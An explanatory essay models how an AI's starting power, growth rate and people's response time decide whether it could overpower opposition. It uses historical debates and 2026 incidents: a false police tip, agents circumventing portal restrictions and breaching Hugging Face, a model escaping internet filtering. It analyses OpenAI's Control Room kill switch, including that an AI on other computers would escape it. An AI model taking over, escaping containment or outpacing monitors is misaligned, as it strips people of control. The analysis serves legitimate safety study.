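# Foom: whether growth rate or starting power makes an AI or upload dangerous

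## What foom means, and the question of taking over ancient Rome

"Foom" is an informal name for the rise of one AI, or of one human mind running on a computer, from modest to overwhelming power within hours to months. The word roughly imitates the sound of something going up in flames. It comes from arguments over whether the makers of the first machine with human-level intelligence would have time to correct a mistake. They could learn from small failures if the machine took decades to become powerful, but if it took a week, they would have to get its goals right beforehand.

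People seldom separate that argument from the one underlying it, about whether the danger comes from how fast such a mind gains power or from how much power it starts with.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, however long that takes. A foom is one way a takeoff can happen, but a takeoff that lasts forty years and involves thousands of firms might not include one. An *upload*, also called a whole brain emulation or em, is a human mind run as software by simulating the person's brain. *Capability* is what a mind can do when given a task and the resources for it. *Power* is what it can bring about in the world against opposition, which depends on resources and position as well as capability. A brilliant chemist in a prison cell has great capability but very little power. *Starting power* is the power an AI or upload has when it first begins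 to act.

### Yudkowsky's definition

The best-known definition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the dangers of AI at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued about foom with the economist Robin Hanson in blog posts from 2008 and in a live debate in 2011. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that checks both men's predictions against later events, quotes Yudkowsky's own summary. He expected "a fast, local increase in capability", with "fast" meaning weeks or hours rather than years or decades. By "FOOM" he meant an AI "way the hell smarter than anything else around" that could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades. He thought this would probably include molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule.

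There are two claims here, one about a rate and one about an end point, and a person can accept either without the other. An AI might go over a weekend from the level of a slow child to that of an average adult. That would be astonishingly fast, and by itself it would threaten nobody. Or AI might pass every human at everything by small steps over half a century, which meets Yudkowsky's description of the end point and misses his rate entirely. (The word "local" adds that a single AI makes the climb alone. Hanson expected AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to grow together.)

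The definition barely specifies the starting point. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critic's essay, adds one in its example of a rise from the capability of one human to that of human civilization in days or hours. The starting point matters because the required growth rate depends on it as well as on the end point and the deadline. Suppose an AI must become a thousand times as powerful to be dangerous, and has a week to do it. It needs ten doublings, one about every 17 hours. If it starts ten times as powerful, it needs fewer than seven, one about every 25 hours, and if it starts at the dangerous level, it needs none.

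Yudkowsky pictured an AI starting with little computing power. A recurring image in the 2011 debate was a brain in a box in a basement, and he had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even from 1996. That picture now looks less plausible. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts that AI advanced after 2012 largely by using far more computing power, and that the amount used for training doubled about every six months until 2020. An AI developed this way is likely to start in a data centre, with much more hardware than Yudkowsky imagined. But if it also needs hardware to grow, it must buy, steal or build more, which the essay points out could take longer and is easier to see. So its starting power looks greater than Yudkowsky pictured, but its growth may be slower.

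"Smarter than anything else around" describes capability, but people fear power, and in the extreme case a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is a lead large enough to defeat all opposition combined. A further question is whether superior capability brings that kind of power.

### A hundred strategists against an empire

Alexander Kruel (2012), in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, argued that foom might well not happen. Kruel, who wrote as XiXiDu on LessWrong, the discussion site where Yudkowsky had published many of his essays, was disputing the Singularity Institute's case for donations. He held that the danger it warned of depended on several premises all being true. Fast *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves AI so that each improvement helps to produce the next, had to be logically possible, physically possible, affordable and the default result of building a general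 AI. Such an AI also had to be developed quickly. Kruel wanted to multiply the probabilities of these premises. Commenters answered that some of the premises imply others, so multiplying their probabilities counts the same doubt twice, and Kruel conceded this point.

Kruel's thought experiment has held up better than his arithmetic. He asks whether 100 world-renowned scientists and military strategists, sent back in time, could easily wipe away the Roman Empire. The group stands for an AI's initial resources, their knowledge for whatever an AI could work out just by thinking, and Rome for our own society. Kruel's answer is no, even if the visitors have machine guns, which stand for the AI's supercomputer. The Romans would adapt, and the ammunition would run out. The visitors couldn't make more, because knowing how a technology works isn't enough to produce it. Making a smartphone, for example,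 takes a whole technological civilization.

This scenario tests starting power without growth, since the hundred stay a hundred and their stock of bullets only shrinks. Kruel defended leaving out growth with two other cases. He doubted that a Babylonian mathematician uploaded into a supercomputer would arrive at modern physics, or that a chimpanzee would reach human intelligence if its brain ran a million times faster. He argued that discovery needs experiments and many people trying unpromising things at once, and that extra computing speed does not obviously provide either.

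One reply gave only the opening of a counter-example: "Imagine a group of 530 Spaniards..." This alludes to Hernán Cortés, whose small expedition landed in Mexico in 1519 and brought down the Aztec capital two years later. Another commenter objected that Rome had more soldiers, better technology and a more robust society than the Aztecs. Kruel answered that the Spaniards won with the help of Tlaxcalan allies, and that most of the other Mesoamerican cultures survived the fall of the Aztecs and held out for over a hundred years. The first commenter conceded that the reply was a cheap shot, then asked whether Kruel would feel vindicated if a future history book reported that superintelligences with trillions of nanobots needed 170 years to clear the last humans out from under the crust of Ganymede. The same commenter thought that one Spaniard with smallpox was a slightly better parallel.

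The Mexican case shows that a few hundred people can topple an empire, but it is poor evidence that knowledge alone is enough. The Spaniards came with horses, steel and gunpowder, and they gained more power by recruiting. Kruel's stranded experts could presumably try recruiting too.

A similar argument had taken place the year before about a better-armed group. *VSA! VSA! VSA!* (2011), a thread on the community site MetaFilter, discussed whether a modern battalion of US Marines could destroy the Rome of Augustus. One commenter thought it would be easy, because the Marines could march on the capital faster than any Roman had ever seen an army move, and the generals would stop coming. Another thought the Marines would fail for lack of supplies. The two views are less opposed than they look. A force strong enough to win before its fuel and ammunition run out doesn't need to grow, while a weaker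 one has to make its own supplies, and its success depends on how quickly it can do so.

On LessWrong, a commenter called Bugmaster considered how a modern engineer would fare in the Roman Empire. The engineer might know how to forge steel, refine petroleum, design circuits and write software. But he would need a computer to write software, and building one requires a long list of things that Roman slaves could not provide. He could enslave everyone on the continent and still not make a single processor. With patience, luck and a long life, he might manage the beginnings of an industry in about a hundred years. Bugmaster called that "hardly a 'FOOM'", and Rome could use that time to stop him.

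That reply depends on the *response time*, which is how long others need to notice a growing danger, decide what to do and do it. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't include this quantity. A century is slow for a foom, and Rome needed far less time than that to send a legion.

One commenter answered that the parable fails here because an upload might have those centuries. It could spend thousands of years of subjective time devising a plan before the humans outside had begun to discuss its advantage. To fit a thousand years of thought into one month, an upload would have to run about 12,000 times as fast as a human brain. Another commenter, asr, replied that Bugmaster had meant a century of action by other people, which superintelligence would not shorten by much. Other events might upset the plan in the meantime, and even a superintelligence could not control all of them.

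Who is right depends on how much of the century's work is thinking. If design and planning take ninety of the hundred years, a very fast mind finishes in little more than ten. But it still needs ninety years if that time is spent digging mines, building furnaces and training workers, and the Romans then have nearly as long as before.

asr also remarked that exponential curves grow slowly at first, and this set off a small dispute over the word "rate". Someone objected that an exponential grows at the same rate all the time (and illustrated the point with x², which is not an exponential). asr answered that the absolute rate of change is hardly constant. They were talking about different things. *Growth rate* in the proportional sense, the percentage gained per unit of time, never changes along an exponential, which is why a single doubling time describes the whole curve. The absolute gain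 changes enormously. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every month gains 1 in its first month and 512 in its tenth. A slow start may therefore reflect nothing more than a small base, and Bugmaster's Romans get their hundred years largely because the engineer begins with next to nothing.

An AI today would start with more than the engineer. The commenter gwern pointed out that it could take over an existing civilization, where the processors, factories and power stations that the engineer lacks are already running. Kruel called this magical thinking and asked how, in practice, an AI would do it. He had argued that companies need real people and years of work, and that an AI could not create a new Intel or Apple without its makers noticing. But he conceded that an AI would be able to take over the world if it already had advanced nanotech assemblers, a condition about starting power rather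 than growth rate.

### One traveller in the year 1

In mid-March 2012 Yvain, better known as the blogger Scott Alexander, turned the question into a game that compared an AI taking over the modern world to a modern person taking over ancient Rome. Yvain thought the analogy understated the AI's advantages. Modern people know more than the Romans did but aren't much more intelligent, whereas an AI might be much more intelligent than we are. A high-tech society also gives a clever saboteur more to exploit, such as nuclear launch systems, which Rome didn't have. Taking over Rome might therefore be an upper bound on the difficulty of taking over the modern world.

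The player arrives in AD 1, alone, with no citizenship, no objects from the future and enough money to live as a patrician for a year. The player knows everything that humans knew in 2012, speaks every language of the day, has the tactical skill of a Caesar or a Napoleon and never loses motivation, but still needs food and sleep. To win, the player must become emperor or conquer the city of Rome with a state under the player's control. The game ends if the player dies, even of old age. Kruel had allowed no growth, but under these rules winning depends entirely on growth, because the player starts with immense capability and hardly any power and has one lifetime to gain more.

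The most elaborate plan began with buying cheap farmland in Spain. Better ploughs, horse collars, fertilizer and penicillin would make the estate rich within a year or two. The profits would pay for trade, then for repeating air rifles of an eighteenth-century design, steam-driven wagons and finally light aircraft. The player who proposed it left out gunpowder because rivals could copy it too easily, and expected to hold Rome in five to ten years at most. A riskier version needed one year and 400 riflemen. Other players relied on persuasion. One would befriend the future emperor Tiberius on Rhodes, impress him with prophecies and become his heir. This would take more than a decade and require knowing the future, and somebody objected that no AI would have that knowledge.

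None of this is evidence of how such a plan would go, because a plan on paper isn't tested against real opposition, such as a provincial governor. The objections to the Spanish scheme are more instructive than its timetable. Working in secret with a group of metalsmiths would draw official attention. The smiths would need training to work to tolerances they had never heard of, and one critic thought the scheme's estimate of a few weeks or months per task was far too short. Guards could keep the smiths from defecting, but someone would have to watch the guards, and anyone could bribe them.

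Nearly all of these problems come from needing other people, and a digital mind would need them less. It could run fast, and it wouldn't have to sleep or grow old. Most importantly, it could make *copies*, which are separate running instances of the same AI or upload. A copy of a trained engineer would need no training, and a copy of a loyal guard would at least be likely to start out loyal. If one copy died, the others could carry on. One player imagined everyone in the thread being sent back together, but as rivals racing for the throne. Copies with a common aim could work together instead, though they would still need a source of steel.

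The discussion of Kruel's post came closest to this in a comment on *hardware overhang*, which is existing computing power beyond what one copy of a new AI needs, available for it to use at once. With enough of it, the commenter wrote, an AI could create "an entire society of co-operating AIs". The Roman traveller has to train each helper from their current level of skill, while an AI with spare machines might go from one worker to thousands before anyone outside had responded.

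Someone else in the same discussion wondered about "a modest FOOM" and asked for the least intelligence an AI would need to endanger humanity. The danger depends on how much power the AI starts with and how fast that power can grow, not on intelligence alone, as the case of Bugmaster's engineer shows.

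## How starting power, growth rate and response time combine

Rome might have beaten both Kruel's hundred strategists and Yvain's lone traveller by reacting soon enough. A small mathematical model can combine starting power, growth rate and response time. It is only an illustration, because nobody can measure power on a single scale and its figures are invented. But it shows the relative importance of each quantity and which assumptions that depends on.

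### Counting doublings

Suppose an AI starts with a millionth of the power it needs to defeat everyone who would oppose it, and its power grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Twenty doublings multiply its power by slightly more than a million, which is enough to win. This takes 20 days if its power doubles every day, and 20 years if it doubles every year.

Write P₀ for starting power, W for the threshold and D for the doubling time. Then:

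time to win = D × log₂(W/P₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from P₀ to W. Doubling time multiplies the whole expression, so an AI that takes twice as long to double takes twice as long to win. Starting power has a much weaker effect because it is inside the logarithm. An AI that starts 100 times stronger needs only about 6.6 fewer doublings (2^6.6 ≈ 100).

| Starting power as a share of the threshold | Doublings needed | Time at a doubling a day | Time at a doubling a year |
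|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 19.9 | 20 days | 20 years |
| One ten-thousandth | 13.3 | 13 days | 13 years |
| One hundredth | 6.6 | 7 days | 7 years |
| One tenth | 3.3 | 3 days | 3 years |
| One half | 1 | 1 day | 1 year |

The AI in the bottom row starts half a million times stronger than the one in the top row, and it wins about 20 times sooner. Any of these AIs would win 365 times sooner if its power doubled every day instead of every year.

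A faster growth rate helps less the closer an AI starts to the threshold. The AI that starts with a millionth of the power it needs and doubles daily wins on day 20. If it doubled every 12 hours, it would win on day 10. Starting about 1,000 times stronger would save the same ten days. But an AI that starts with a quarter of what it needs is only two doublings away, so starting twice as strong would save it as much time as doubling twice as fast. Above roughly 37% of the threshold, a 1% increase in starting power saves more time than a 1% cut in doubling time. So rate matters more than starting power for AIs that begin far below the threshold.

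Starting power has such a weak effect because an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, apart from its vertical scale. An AI that starts 100 times stronger follows the same curve as the weaker one but starts 6.6 doublings further along.

Unlike an exponential curve, the x² curve from the 2012 dispute over the word "rate" takes longer to quadruple as x increases. It quadruples between x = 1 and x = 2, but starting from x = 10, it takes until x = 20. An AI whose power followed x² would gain more each month than the month before, but its doubling time would keep lengthening. A growing monthly gain therefore does not prove that growth is exponential. To tell the difference, an observer has to compare each gain with the power the AI already had.

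For anyone trying to stop the AI, the proportional growth rate sets the deadline. The absolute amounts affect when people notice, because they are likely to see missing money or computers in use rather than a percentage. The AI that starts with a millionth of the threshold and doubles daily has only about a thousandth of it on day 10. It has about half on day 19 and gains the rest the next day, so the slow start helps its opponents only if they act during it.

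### Whether a response comes in time

Suppose the first visible signs of danger appear when the AI has a thousandth of the threshold power. It then needs about ten more doublings to reach the threshold. If its opponents take 30 days to respond, they succeed only if the AI's doubling time is more than three days.

The outcome is very sensitive to the doubling time. If the AI's power doubles every week, it has about 2% of what it needs to win when the response arrives. If it doubles every four days, it has about 18%, and if it doubles every two days, it has 33 times what it needs. People who overestimate the doubling time by a factor of two could therefore think they still have plenty of time when it is too late to stop the AI.

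Starting power doesn't affect this calculation if the AI begins below the level at which others can see it. An AI that begins with a millionth of the threshold and one that begins with a ten-thousandth both have ten doublings left when the signs appear. The stronger start only shortens the time before anyone would act. Starting power does matter if the AI begins above that level. One that starts with a tenth of the threshold is 3.3 doublings away from it, so a 30-day response works only if the doubling time is more than nine days.

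Defenders can improve their chances by detecting the AI earlier or responding faster. If they could detect it at a millionth of the threshold, they would have 20 doublings instead of ten in which to respond, and a 30-day response would work against any doubling time longer than a day and a half. Cutting the response to 15 days without improving detection would achieve the same result, so making detection a thousand times more sensitive helps as much here as responding twice as fast. Such sensitive detection would also presumably raise many false alarms, since a great many harmless programs must have a millionth of the power needed to defeat everyone.

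It also matters what people monitor. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which tries to forecast how quickly AI will go from useful to transformative, separates the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of its impact on the world. Either can be faster than the other. If regulation or safety concerns keep advanced AI out of the economy, its capabilities might rise quickly while its effects spread over decades. In the report's extreme case, regulation prevents almost any economic effect until an AI suddenly takes power by force, so the impact arrives all at once. Someone watching economic statistics would have seen no warning. Davidson therefore treats economic growth as a lagging indicator that may show little until long after dangerous capabilities exist.

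Davidson also expects a faster takeoff to leave fewer people paying attention and less time to respond. In the model above, signs appear at the same level whatever the doubling time. If Davidson is right, faster growth would also make people notice at a higher level, which would further shorten the time they have to respond.

### Other kinds of growth

All of this assumes that the AI starts below the threshold and grows exponentially until it reaches it. An AI that started above the threshold, if that is possible, would need no growth, so its doubling time would be irrelevant and no response could come early enough.

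An AI's power grows exponentially only if its gains produce further gains in proportion. This might happen for a while if the AI stole money, rented computers with it and used them to steal more. If it instead received the same number of new computers every month, its growth would be roughly linear. The time it took to win would then be the additional power it needed divided by the power it gained per month.

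Suppose two AIs both start with a millionth of the threshold and gain another millionth on the first day. They are then equally powerful, but if one doubles daily, it reaches the threshold on day 20, while the other, if it keeps gaining a millionth a day, needs more than 2,700 years. Under linear growth, a stronger start saves time in proportion to the share of the threshold it covers. Starting 100 times stronger would save the linear AI only 99 days, while starting at half the threshold would save it about half the time.

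Growth can also stop, for instance when no more chips or electricity are available. Suppose the AI doubles daily at first and slows as it approaches a ceiling at a tenth of the threshold. If it follows a logistic curve, the standard model of such growth, it reaches half that ceiling after 16 or 17 days, then levels off and never wins. Growing twice as fast would only bring it to the ceiling sooner. A ceiling above the threshold matters much less. A ceiling at twice the threshold, for example, delays victory by about a day.

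Some ceilings limit how many times over the AI can multiply its power, which makes its starting power decisive. Davidson's model of the economy has such a ceiling. If physical capital and technology stay the same, even infinite thinking by AIs raises economic output only about fourfold, because building a house, for example, takes materials and machinery as well as thought. Suppose, purely as an analogy, that an AI could at most quadruple its power before it had to build new factories. It would have to start with at least a quarter of the threshold to win without them, however fast it grew. New factories would raise the ceiling, but only as fast as somebody could build them.

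The most important exception is *hyperbolic growth*, in which the doubling time itself keeps getting shorter. A simple equation for it is:

dP/dt = kP^(1+e)

In the equation dP/dt = kP^(1+e), P is the AI's power, dP/dt is the power it gains per unit of time, and k is a constant. The parameter e, which is not the mathematical constant 2.718, determines how strongly greater power speeds up further growth. Dividing both sides by P gives the proportional growth rate, kP^e. If e is zero, that rate is constant and the growth is exponential. If e is greater than zero, the rate rises with P.

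To find out how long this growth takes, move everything involving P to one side, which gives dP/P^(1+e) = k dt. Adding up the left side from P₀ to infinity gives 1/(e P₀^e), and adding up the right side gives k times the elapsed time. P therefore becomes infinite after a finite time:

time to blow-up = 1/(e k P₀^e)

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world by the blow-up time. If the threshold is far above the starting point and e is not too small, the AI crosses the threshold only slightly before the blow-up time.

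Starting power now affects how quickly the AI's power doubles. Suppose e = 1 and an AI starts at a millionth of the threshold and takes a day to double its power. The second doubling takes half a day, the third a quarter, and so on, so the AI completes the 20 doublings it needs within two days. An AI that starts 100 times stronger under the same equation reaches the threshold in about 29 minutes. Under exponential growth, the same head start reduced the time from 20 days to 13.

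A much smaller e still matters. With e = 0.1, the second doubling takes only about 7% less time than the first, which an observer could easily miss. Yet if the first doubling takes a day, the AI wins after about 11 days instead of 20, and starting 100 times stronger cuts those 11 days roughly in half.

Hyperbolic growth also invalidates the defenders' calculation. In the example with e = 1, the AI that started with a millionth of the threshold power reaches a thousandth of it after almost two days. It then needs just under three minutes to reach the threshold, while an exponentially growing AI with a doubling time of one day would need ten more days.

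World output appears to have grown this way between 1100 and 1913. *Takeoff speeds report*, using estimates by the economist David Roodman, puts its doubling time at 1,055 years in 1100, 539 in 1500, 223 in 1820, 83 in 1870 and 33 in 1913. Each doubling time is roughly two to three times as long as the next. In the hyperbolic equation that ratio is 2 to the power e, so these figures correspond to an e between 1 and about 1.4.

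Then the pattern broke. Five more halvings after 1913 would have cut the doubling time to about one year by 2019, but it was 19 years. So hyperbolic growth can stop even after centuries. These figures also describe a whole economy, so they are weak evidence about how a single AI would gain power over opponents.

A well-known definition of a slow takeoff uses the same ratio. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and so on. His best guess in 2017 was that each doubling would take about half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes eight years and each later one takes exactly half as long as the last, output would become infinite after 16 years. A takeoff can therefore be slow in Christiano's sense and still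 be hyperbolic, with almost all of its warning time at the beginning.

In Davidson's best guess, the doubling time falls to a third or a quarter of its previous length at each of a couple of steps, then roughly halves each time. Davidson also gives more than a 20% chance that it falls to less than an eighth in a single step. After such a step, a response fast enough for the previous doubling could be far too slow for the next. The main thing that might make AI's growth accelerate is AI improving AI.

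### How long responses took in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how long people take to notice an AI misbehaving, decide what to do and stop it. None of them involved an AI growing towards overwhelming power, so they are evidence only about response times.

On July 18, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, shut down the automated test responsible and told the police on October 7, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the "two-month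 delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

Noticing took 72 days, and telling the police took nine more. An 81-day response to an AI with ten doublings left is fast enough only if each doubling takes more than about eight days.

The case may exaggerate how slow people would be in an emergency. The tip went to spam, never reached an investigator and did little harm, so there was little to attract attention. But Claude was not hiding from anyone, and an AI that expected people to stop it would have reason to leave fewer traces than a signed-off web form. The spam filter protected the investigators without anybody knowing there was a problem. A defence already in place needs no response time, though it blocks only certain kinds of trouble.

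There were other delays. An AI agent apparently run by OpenAI got round restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal in June, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the authorities heard about it only in September. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks beforehand. Those signs did not lead to a response that prevented the break-in, so noticing a problem has to include understanding what the warning signs mean.

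On September 20, a research model that OpenAI was training found a gap in its internet filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, TechSpot reports. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, so most of the delay was in stopping the model rather than noticing the problem.

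OpenAI has since made that part much faster. In November it introduced a system that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identification number, which it sends to the software running a model whenever it needs output. The software then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a monitoring system or a researcher cancels its authorization through Control Room, and the software refuses any further requests. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the software reuses Control Room's recent answers, stored in a cache, instead of checking every time. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail.

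If this had taken effect on September 20 as soon as a person acknowledged the alert, the incident would have lasted under 19 minutes instead of about two hours and 48 minutes. In the Philadelphia case it would have made almost no difference, because nobody gave an order to stop for 72 days. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when the instruction reaches Control Room, and someone or something must first decide to send it. Once stopping takes seconds, nearly all of the response time is spent noticing the problem and deciding to act, which a faster stop cannot shorten.

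OpenAI has set time targets for both raising an alert and responding to it. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the rule is to pause the activity.

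If everything went to plan and each step took as long as the targets allow, the full response would take about an hour, of which the 35-second stop would be roughly 1%. With ten doublings left, an hour is fast enough only if the doubling time is longer than about six minutes. The stop alone would be fast enough for a doubling time of 3.5 seconds, so considering only the stop makes the protection seem far better than it is.

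The first 30 minutes of the hour start when the monitoring system flags the activity, which may be long after the activity began. Before the summer's changes, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model used tools, so an unmonitored run could have gone unnoticed indefinitely. Wider monitoring fixes some of this, but OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

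Deciding is slow partly because a mistaken stop is expensive. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how many false alarms have led to interventions. If there are many, the people who receive the alerts will have good reason to check before they act. OpenAI's August rule sensibly makes a pause the default when the teams are still unsure after 30 minutes. But the rule covers one activity at a time, and stopping a company's most advanced work is a much bigger decision.

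OpenAI has made that decision more than once. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its newest models. After the September incident it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company later cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common industry standards. With such standards, a developer could be cautious without falling behind its rivals.

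In the model, an 11-day pause that stops all growth delays the AI's victory by 11 days and leaves its doubling time unchanged. The pause postpones 11 doublings for an AI that doubles daily, but hardly matters for one that doubles yearly. Its lasting value depends on how people use it. If they halve their response time during the pause, they can then cope with an AI that grows twice as fast.

Governments take longer to respond. A bill that Illinois recently passed requires AI developers to report critical safety failures within 72 hours, according to CPO Magazine. Even with that short deadline, an AI that doubled in power every day would be eight times as powerful by the time the report was due, and the authorities would only just have started to consider what to do. Davidson expects people to struggle to keep up with events once the world economy grows by 20% a year, doubling in just under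 four years. If people struggle to keep up with that, they would need most of their responses in place before doubling times fell to days or hours.

Control Room is limited in reach as well as speed. It works by refusing requests for output that pass through OpenAI's research infrastructure. CIOL adds that the program that made the requests may keep running after its authorization ends, although it gets nothing more from the model. An AI running on somebody else's computers would not need Control Room's permission, and the 35 seconds would not apply to it.

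## What copying adds to a digital mind's power

The easiest way to double a digital mind's power is to double the number of copies, so writers on the subject sometimes call copy-and-paste a superpower. An AI that does one person's work could become a workforce of millions within a day if enough computers already exist to run the copies. It is less clear whether this counts as a fast growth rate or high starting power.

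"Superpower" also has a stricter meaning. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named six superpowers that an AI might use to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for an online reading group, lists them as improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An ability counts only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilization combined. Copying isn't on the list. It multiplies whatever skills a mind already has, so its value depends on the mind. For example, a spreadsheet program isn't dangerous even though hundreds of millions of computers run the same one.

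### From one trained mind to many

A human child takes nine months to gestate and two or three decades to become productive. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Kaj Sotala (2012) put the cost of raising one in the United States at $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years. A digital mind needs that kind of investment only once. After that, anyone with the file can copy it quickly, paying only for the hardware to run it. Sotala sorted the advantages of digital minds into four groups: better hardware, the ability to improve themselves, easier co-operation, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. He put copying under co-operation, but it also helps with self-improvement.

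Because a digital mind can be trained once and then copied, its training can cost far more than any human education. Spending $1 billion to train a single worker would be absurd, but spread over a million copies it comes to $1,000 each. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, suggests that a firm could sensibly give its AIs the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field, decades of business case studies and a close knowledge of every system the firm relies on.

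Copies also start work at once, without the training that Yvain's traveller would have had to give each Roman smith. They know everything the original knew when it was copied, including judgment and skills that nobody has written down. Patel imagines Google with a million software engineers, all as good as its most famous ones.

Saving a mind makes it reusable. Sotala describes a proposal by Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, for keeping uploads rested and motivated. Someone saves the upload in that state, runs it until it tires, then deletes the tired copy and starts again from the saved one. A mind could also experiment by making thousands of copies of itself, altering each in a different way, testing them for a long time and keeping only the ones that had improved. A copy can also run for one job and stop when the job ends, which is how most AI agents already work.

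Besides copying individuals, an AI firm could duplicate an entire team, with all its working habits, and put the copies to work on a thousand projects. It could also replace Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of a single chief executive. A human firm can't put its best team on two projects at once. Patel quotes gwern, a commenter in the 2012 debate, who explains that excellent companies don't take over every market by cloning themselves because they consist of people, who aren't interchangeable or easy to copy. Patel is only 25% sure that AI firms would work roughly this way, and the idea also assumes that large teams of copies work well together, which they may not.

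Sotala gives a reason why copies might co-operate better than people do. In large groups of people, each member gains by leaving the effort to the others, because one person's contribution makes almost no difference to the result. Identical copies with the same goals and no interest in their own survival would not have this problem, and would not need to police each other. Sotala doesn't assume that uploads would be like this. They might co-operate no better than people do now, unless they came to accept being deleted as long as other copies survived.

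### Pooling what the copies learn

Shulman's refreshed upload is always as keen as on Monday morning, but it forgets what it learned that week. Copies that work separately have a similar problem, since each learns things the others don't know. People solve this by teaching, which is slow.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) that digital minds have a much better way to share knowledge than people do. What a person has learned lies in the connections of their particular brain and dies with them. Other people can acquire that knowledge only by imitating what the person says and does. A digital neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, that give the strength of each connection. The same list works on any suitable machine, so thousands of machines can run exactly the same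 network.

Suppose three copies of a network all have a weight of 0.50 on some connection. The first reads a chemistry textbook and calculates that it would predict the text better if that weight rose by 0.04. The second reads case law and calculates a fall of 0.01, and the third reads a novel and calculates a rise of 0.03. The average is a rise of 0.02, so all three set the weight to 0.52. They do the same for every other weight. The copies are still identical, and each has learned something from all three texts, though it read only one.

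This step is mathematically the same as a single network learning from all three books together, and developers routinely train large models this way. A thousand copies get through a thousand times as much material in a day as one copy, but they need a thousand times the hardware, so pooling saves time but not computation.

Hinton thinks the gain over human teaching is enormous. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimated that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their changes. If a spoken sentence carries 100 bits, matching that would take ten billion sentences. The abstract of his 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, describes digital networks as "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". That probably exaggerates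 how much useful information they share, because a trillion small adjustments to weights don't amount to a trillion facts. But pooling helps explain how a chatbot can know, by Hinton's estimate, thousands of times more than any one person.

The method works only while the copies have nearly the same weights. If two copies learn separately for a long time, the same connection may play a different role in each, and averaging can then damage both. This rarely happens in ordinary use, because most chatbots don't change their weights during a conversation. Instead, the company collects data and trains a new version later. Patel expects future AI firms to also combine what their copies learn in other ways, such as written summaries, direct exchange of the networks' internal states and precise edits to the weights.

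### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Roughly 10,000 of them worked on the problem for about 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*

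OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company used groups of AI agents to work on several famous problems at once, starting on September 1. For Navier–Stokes, it asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down, so it didn't have to guess the answer in advance. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours solving a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to read. When a further-trained version of the model became available partway through, the company switched the agents to it, improving all of them at once in a way that no human research team can match.

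The agents shared their findings in writing, sending 2.7 million messages within their groups. OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received a digest of these ideas. Sharing findings this way didn't require averaging weights, though training the improved model presumably had.

OpenAI hasn't said how far one agent, or a hundred, would have got on Navier–Stokes in the same time, so it's hard to separate the effect of copying from the model's ability. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's effort and a rival one by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge both relied heavily on a strategy devised by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Mathematics also suits copies unusually well because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check the result.

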